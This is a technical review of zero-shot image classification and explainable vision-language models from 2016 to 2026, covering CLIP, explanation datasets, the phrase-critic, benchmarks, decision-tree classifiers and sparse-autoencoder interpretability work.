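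Both methods greatly reduced the bias. Chen and colleagues list harmonic means on AWA of 27.5 for ALE, 59.6 for feature generation and 64.1 for the aligned autoencoders. They also show that a classifier for seen animals alone can reach 92.8% on AWA2, while a 2019 refinement of feature generation reached 70.6% on those animals, because some artificial features of unseen animals resemble real features of seen ones.

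Chen and colleagues tried to determine whether a picture shows a seen class before identifying which class it is. This works when unseen classes look different from seen ones. On CUB, where the unseen birds look much like the seen ones, their harmonic mean was 49.8, below the 53.6 of the feature generator they had built on.

All these methods also depend on the unseen classes having something in common with the seen ones. *Improving Generalized Zero Shot Learning by Exploring the Diverse Semantics* (2024) tested four existing methods that scored between 42 and 48 on CUB. When the unseen birds were replaced with classes from AWA2 and SUN, the scores fell to between 2 and 12.

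### Zero-shot learning after CLIP

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, an image network and a text network trained together on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP scores a picture against a sentence with a dot product, as Reed and colleagues had done for birds. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with sentences such as "a photo of a western grebe" and "a photo of a Laysan albatross" and picks the best match.

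People call this zero-shot classification, but the term has changed its meaning. CLIP needs no labelled examples from the user, though it may well have trained on thousands of captioned photos of grebes. *Learning Adaptive and Visually Aligned Conditions for Generative Zero-Shot Learning* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists CLIP's accuracy on CUB as 55.2% for unseen species and 54.8% for seen ones. The two are almost equal because CLIP did not train specifically on the benchmark's 150 seen species. CLIP therefore avoids the bias that ALE showed, but there is no assurance that the unseen species were new to it.

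Xian, Schiele and Akata could easily remove the overlap they found in 1,000 ImageNet classes because they only had to compare two lists of names. Hundreds of millions of captions are harder to check this way. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often each concept occurs in the pre-training data and compared the counts with the accuracy of 34 models. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the count. If having ten times as many pictures of a bird raises accuracy by 10 points, raising it by another 10 takes a hundred times the original number. The trend held after they controlled for test pictures that closely resembled training pictures. On this evidence, a good zero-shot score for a common bird is weak evidence of how the model would do on a bird absent from its training data.

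Researchers still use the 2017 protocol. Pu and colleagues follow its splits and report the harmonic mean on AWA2, CUB and SUN. For CUB they list 73.8 for a method from 2023 and 73.6 for one from 2024, about twice ALE's score in 2017, but the image features have also changed. Their own method uses DINOv2, a network that researchers at Meta trained on 142 million pictures. The 2017 splits ensure only that the unseen test classes are not in the 1,000-class ImageNet subset, so a network trained on a larger collection may already have seen some of them. *ZeroDiff++* (2026) avoids this problem by using a ResNet-101 trained on the ImageNet subset. Its class embeddings for CUB are 1,024 numbers extracted from written descriptions, the kind that Reed and colleagues introduced in 2016.

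Researchers are still working on feature generation, and one recent method is trained similarly to the 2016 explanation model. In *Incentivizing Generative Zero-Shot Learning via Outcome-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Visual Cues*, Hou, Sun and Fan (2026) reward a generator according to the probability that a frozen classifier gives to the right class, and subtract a running average of the rewards as a baseline. They report a gain of 4.7% over earlier methods.

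Telling similar birds apart from text alone remains hard. *CAST* (2026) uses CLIP's text networks to add new classes to existing image classifiers. In most of the combinations tested, accuracy on unseen classes was 60–80% on AWA2 but only 22–36% on CUB. ALE reached 54.9% on CUB nine years earlier, using attributes that people had annotated picture by picture.

One way of using text with CLIP seemed to restore an advantage of attribute models, which is that people could read the reasons for a prediction. A language model such as GPT-3 lists typical features of each class, and CLIP scores the picture against sentences such as "a western grebe, which has a red eye". The score for the grebe is the average over its sentences, so a user can see which features contributed most.

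Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), including Akata and Schmid, tested whether the features mattered. In *Waffling around for Performance*, they replaced the features with random words and strings of characters, and accuracy improved by about as much as with the real descriptions. The benefit seems to come largely from averaging over several varied sentences. Broad context, such as the fact that all the classes are birds, did help because it clarifies ambiguous names like "crane". But every sentence about the grebe also contains the words "western grebe", which may be enough for a high score. A user who sees the red eye at the top of the list therefore cannot conclude that CLIP recognised the bird by its eye, even though that score is a real part of the calculation.

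## Explanation research from Berkeley and Amsterdam to Tübingen and Munich, 2016 to 2026

The 2016 model trained on descriptions because nobody had a large dataset of people explaining how they could tell what a picture shows. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) collected two such datasets and built a model that writes a reason and highlights part of the picture.

### Sentences written as explanations

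The first dataset, ACT-X, has 18,030 pictures of people doing 397 activities. Workers completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because" in at least ten words, without naming the activity. Each picture has three of these explanations.

The second, VQA-X, is for visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a photograph. It has about 42,000 explanations for nearly 33,000 pairs of questions and answers. The researchers avoided questions such as "What is the color of the banana?", because people find it hard to explain how they see a colour. They also included pairs of similar pictures for which the same question has different answers. The answer to "Is the water calm?" is "no" for a picture with waves and foam and "yes" for one in which the water reflects the sun. A model that had memorised one reason for all questions about water would get one of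 the two wrong.

The workers knew the right answer and explained why it was right rather than why a model had chosen it, so their sentences are still justifications.

To answer the question, the model first divides the picture into a 14 × 14 grid and gives each cell a weight, producing an attention map whose weights add up to 1. It uses these weights to average the image features, so a cell with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the answer. A second component then takes the picture, the question and the chosen answer, computes a new attention map, and passes the weighted features to an LSTM that writes the reason. The highlighted regions come from this second map, not the one used to answer the question.

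The two maps can differ. In the 2016 preprint, Park and colleagues showed both for a picture of a skier. The answering map highlighted the skis and legs, while the explaining map highlighted other evidence that the sentence mentioned. They regarded the comparison as a kind of introspection, but the published version presents only the second map as the explanation.

Park and colleagues also asked people to mark the regions that justified each answer, and measured how well each map agreed with them. A score of 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking of cells. On VQA-X the answering map scored 0.22 and the explaining map 0.34. On ACT-X the scores were 0.01 and 0.39. The researchers concluded that learning to write reasons helps a model point to the evidence. But on ACT-X, users saw regions a person might choose, while the map behind the answer was almost unrelated to those regions.

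Two tests with human participants compared versions of the model. In the first, judges compared generated sentences with human explanations, without knowing which was which. In the second, people guessed whether the system had answered correctly. The table gives the percentage of generated sentences rated at least as good as the human ones in the first test, and the percentage of correct guesses in the second.

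| Model | Training sentences | Second attention map | Rating, VQA-X | Rating, ACT-X | Guesses, VQA-X | Guesses, ACT-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | – | – | – | 57.5 | 51.5 |
| 2016 model | descriptions | no | – | 17.4 | – | – |
| New model | descriptions | yes | 34.5 | 22.9 | 66.5 | 72.5 |
| New model | explanations | no | 40.1 | 21.4 | 61.5 | 76.5 |
| New model | explanations | yes | 45.1 | 38.2 | 70.0 | 80.5 |

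On ACT-X, neither the better training sentences nor the attention map raised the rating much alone, but together they more than doubled the 2016 model's rating. These models received the correct answer as input. When the full model had to explain its own prediction instead, its CIDEr score fell from 58.7 to 22.0.

In the guessing test, people saw the picture, the question, the correct answer and the explanation. They had to guess whether the system's own answer, which they didn't see, was right, and it was right half the time. The system wrote each explanation to justify its answer. If it mistook an activity for vacuuming, it justified vacuuming, and anyone who knew the correct answer could spot the mistake. Printing the system's answer would have let people guess perfectly. The improvement in guessing therefore shows that the explanations fit the answers, but it is not evidence that the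 stated reasons led to them. People who use such a system normally don't have the correct answer to compare with.

### Checking sentences against the picture

Akata had moved to Amsterdam when she and her Berkeley colleagues returned to the bird model. In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged that it sometimes named typical but absent features. Their solution, the phrase-critic, is a network that ranks candidate sentences by how well they match the picture:

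1. The 2016 model generates 100 sentences for a photograph.
2. A program uses simple grammar rules to extract phrases such as "red beak" and "black face".
3. A grounding model, trained on a large collection of general photographs, finds the region that best matches each phrase and scores the match.
4. The phrase-critic combines the phrases, the features of their regions and the match scores into one relevance score for the sentence.
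5. The program discards sentences that the 2016 model considers too improbable, and chooses the one with the highest relevance score from the rest.

Averaging the match scores would not be enough, because scores for different phrases are not comparable. A correct "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correct "yellow eye", since a belly has a less definite outline. Without the last step, the critic would rank sentences higher for mentioning the same visible long neck twice.

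To train the critic, the researchers took human sentences and changed some of the details, for example turning a "red head" into a "black head". They made ten false sentences per photograph. Sentences from other photographs were less useful, because they were often either obviously wrong or accidentally true. For each pair, training minimises

$$L = \max(0,\; S_{\text{false}} - S_{\text{true}} + 1)$$

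where $S$ is the relevance score. If the true sentence scores 1.2 and the false one 0.7, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero when the true sentence leads by at least 1.

In the human evaluation that found errors in about half of the 2016 model's sentences, the critic raised the share of fully correct sentences by 8 to 10 points. The paper's table gives an increase from 52.10% to 61.97%, while its text gives 51.49% and 59.67%. The share of correct phrases rose by only 1.3 points. Perhaps the critic tended to select sentences with fewer phrases, which have fewer chances to be wrong, or perhaps the mistakes were concentrated in fewer sentences. In an earlier, more encouraging test on 100 photographs, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2017) found in *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* that 85% of the attributes matched the image with the critic, against 79% without it.

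The method still made some errors, such as choosing a sentence that gave a red beak to a black-beaked bird holding a red fruit. But it also worked outside the bird data. When captions might contain one wrong word, the critic classified 87% of them correctly, compared with 64% for the best earlier method tested.

The critic can also produce counterfactual explanations of why a bird is not some other species. To explain why a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant, the program finds the most similar photograph of a cormorant, takes the phrases from its explanation, and scores each one against the auklet. "Long flat bill" scores lowest, so the program writes that the bird is not a cormorant because it does not have a long flat bill.

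This is a reasonable way to teach someone the difference between the two birds, but it does not establish what would have changed the classifier's decision. Finding that out would require altering the bill in the photograph and running the classifier again. The phrase-critic makes sentences more accurate about the bird without connecting them more closely to the decision. It may also remove a useful warning, since a user who reads about a red eye that isn't there can at least see that something is wrong.

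### Comparing explanation models

Written explanations soon spread to other tasks. In 2018 Jinkyu Kim, Akata and others applied them to self-driving cars. *Explainable Observer-Classifier for Explainable Binary Decisions* (Alaniz and Akata, 2019) quotes one such explanation, which says that a car accelerates because there are no other cars in its lane. But research groups tested their systems in different ways, so it was unclear which explained best. *e-ViL* (Kayser and colleagues, 2021) compared four models on three datasets using the same procedure.

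The three datasets were VQA-X, VCR and e-SNLI-VE. VCR contains questions about scenes from films, which often require guessing what people want or will do next. e-SNLI-VE was new and has over 430,000 examples, each pairing a picture with a sentence. The model decides whether the picture makes the sentence true, makes it false or leaves the matter open. Its human explanations came from an older dataset about pairs of sentences, so the researchers had to filter out many that no longer fitted.

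For each model and dataset, they drew 300 examples that the model had answered correctly. Three annotators first answered the question themselves, then judged whether the explanation justified the answer. "Yes" counted as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. The table shows the averages as percentages.

| Source of explanation | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
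| PJ-X (the model from *Multimodal Explanations*) | 65.4 | 59.6 | 52.7 | 59.2 |
| FME | 63.2 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 60.1 |
| RVT | 67.1 | 59.4 | 61.8 | 62.8 |
| e-UG | 71.5 | 68.9 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
| People | 84.5 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 79.3 |

The researchers' own model, e-UG, did best. It passes detailed features of the picture and the question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. RVT also uses GPT-2 but tells it nothing about the picture except a list of object labels. RVT still did better on average than PJ-X and FME, which use image features. A capable language model can apparently write a convincing reason from the question, the answer and very little of the picture. This is easy for some questions. If the answer is "surfing", then "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard" is a safe guess.

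Kayser and colleagues also checked whether automatic scores agreed with the human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the explanations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. BERTScore had the highest correlation, at 0.293. The correlation was 0.288 for METEOR and 0.245 for CIDEr, and on VCR it was 0.093 for CIDEr. The 2016 bird paper relied heavily on METEOR and CIDEr, so these low correlations are a reason to treat its results with caution, even though its averages over many sentences are more reliable than the scores of single sentences and birds are simpler to describe than film scenes.

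The benchmark also has an overall score, which multiplies the explanation rating by the accuracy of the answers. On e-SNLI-VE, e-UG gets 0.795 × 0.689 = 0.548. Explanations of wrong answers get no credit, which the researchers call a simplification. Withholding credit makes sense for justifications, since there is no good reason for a wrong answer, but someone looking for faults in a model most needs accurate explanations of its mistakes. Kayser and colleagues leave faithfulness to future work. In 2022 Akata's group added CLEVR-X, a dataset of questions about computer-generated scenes, with explanations produced automatically from a complete record of the objects in each scene.

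### Building the explanation into the decision

Another approach is to design the classifier so that it must reach its decision through steps people can read. *Learning Decision Trees Recurrently Through Communication* (Alaniz, Marcos and colleagues, 2019; published at CVPR 2021) splits the classifier into two networks, and only the second network receives the picture. The first network chooses an attribute, such as "black wings", and the second returns a yes or a no. The first network then stores the answer, updates its class probabilities and chooses the next question.

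Each answer gives one bit, so seven questions can separate at most 2⁷ = 128 classes, and the 200 species in CUB require at least eight questions on the longest path. After training, the researchers can write out the first network as an ordinary decision tree that makes the same predictions from the same answers.

The training objective puts 80% of the weight on identifying the class and 20% on matching the human attribute annotations. The first network learns which questions to ask, and on CUB it used only 38 of the 312 attributes. The readable steps reduced accuracy only slightly. On CUB, the game reached 77.9%, against 79.0% for an ordinary network and 70.6% for a conventional decision tree built on predicted attributes. On AWA2, the animal dataset, the game reached 98.1% and the ordinary network 98.2%.

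These explanations are more faithful than the generated sentences because the first network has no information about the picture except the answers. If it identifies a bird after a "yes" to "black wings", that answer was an input to the decision. The second network, which gives the answers, is still opaque. Its training labels describe the typical bird of each species rather than the bird in the photograph, so it could recognise the species first and then give the answers typical of that species.

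Two of its mistakes suggest that it does respond to the picture. The system answered "no" to black wings for a green kingfisher in flight, whose black wings were not visible, and classified it as a belted kingfisher. It also classified a female Baltimore oriole, which lacked the male's black crown, as a prothonotary warbler. In both cases a user can find the question where the decision went wrong, which was not possible with the 2016 model's sentences.

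Alaniz and Akata had used an earlier, less accurate version of the system to test whether such errors are visible. On AWA2, its answers agreed with the human annotations 97.2% of the time for correctly classified pictures and 84.0% for misclassified ones. On CUB the figures were 75.3% and 71.5%, so a wrong answer about a bird was only a weak sign of a wrong species. They took the high overall agreement as evidence that the model was faithful to its explanations, but agreement with annotators only shows that the answers are accurate, and the reason to call the system faithful is its design.

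In the published version, users also chose which model's set of three important attributes better fitted a photograph. They chose the question game's set in 48% of comparisons with a network that weighs all attributes at once, and that network's set in 17%. Like the tests of the bird sentences, this measures how well an explanation fits the picture.

### Looking inside vision-language models

The question game requires a specially designed classifier, but many applications now use large models such as CLIP that others have already trained. In Munich, Akata's group has studied what goes on inside these models. The numbers that CLIP computes for a picture, often called neurons, are hard to interpret individually because a single neuron may respond to both mobile phones and rulers.

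Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, separated such mixtures with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites CLIP's list of numbers $v$ as a longer list $a$, then reconstructs the original from it:

$$a = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v - b)\right), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}a + b$$

The matrices $W$ and the vector $b$ are learned. The function $\sigma$ sets all but a few entries of $a$ to zero, leaving about 20 in most of the experiments. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{v}$ as close to $v$ as possible. Because so few of the new neurons can be active at once, each tends to specialise in one kind of content, such as parrots.

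To measure this, the researchers scored each neuron by how closely the pictures that activate it resemble one another. CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01 at best, while the best new neurons scored between 0.57 and 0.86 even when there were no more new neurons than original ones. With 64 times as many, the best reached 1.00. In 1,000 comparisons, people judged which of two sets of pictures was more uniform, and they agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% for neurons with nearly equal scores and 93.5% for those with scores furthest apart.

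The researchers also inserted the autoencoder into LLaVA, a model that combines CLIP's image network with a language model, to see how changing neurons affected its output. In one test, they showed LLaVA a blank white picture and asked for a short love poem. As they increased the value of a neuron that responds to pencils, the poem gradually became a text about pencils. When they lowered the neuron for knives to negative values, LLaVA first described the knives in a photograph as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the strawberries next to them.

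A larger test of 1,000 neurons used one-word answers and measured how similar each answer was to the pictures that most activate the neuron. Changing the neuron raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of pictures and class names score 0.185, and correct pairs score 0.283.

These experiments are better evidence of how the model works than a fluent sentence, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its output changed accordingly. They still don't fully explain an ordinary answer. Setting a neuron to a high value shows that it can affect the text, but not how much it contributes without intervention. With 20 active neurons, the reconstruction captured 66.8% of the variation in CLIP's features, so some of what CLIP uses may be missing. A label such as "pencil" is also a person's interpretation of the pictures that activate the neuron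 most.

Akata and her co-authors published further work with sparse autoencoders in 2026, on text and on time series. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026), also from her group, returns to classifying pictures by name. Its method, EZPC, converts CLIP's vectors for the picture and the predicted class into scores for a list of named concepts. It multiplies the two scores for each concept and shows the ten largest products. The label-embedding models of 2013 used attributes in a similar way.

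For a photograph of the sea, the leading concepts include a beach and reefs, but also a hammock and a paddleboard that are not in the picture. For cardinals, they include a red crest on the head, but also "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. The phrase-critic would try to remove such false descriptions, but they can be informative in an introspective explanation. If the concept scores reflect CLIP's own calculation, the hammock shows that CLIP recognises the sea partly through things people associate with it.
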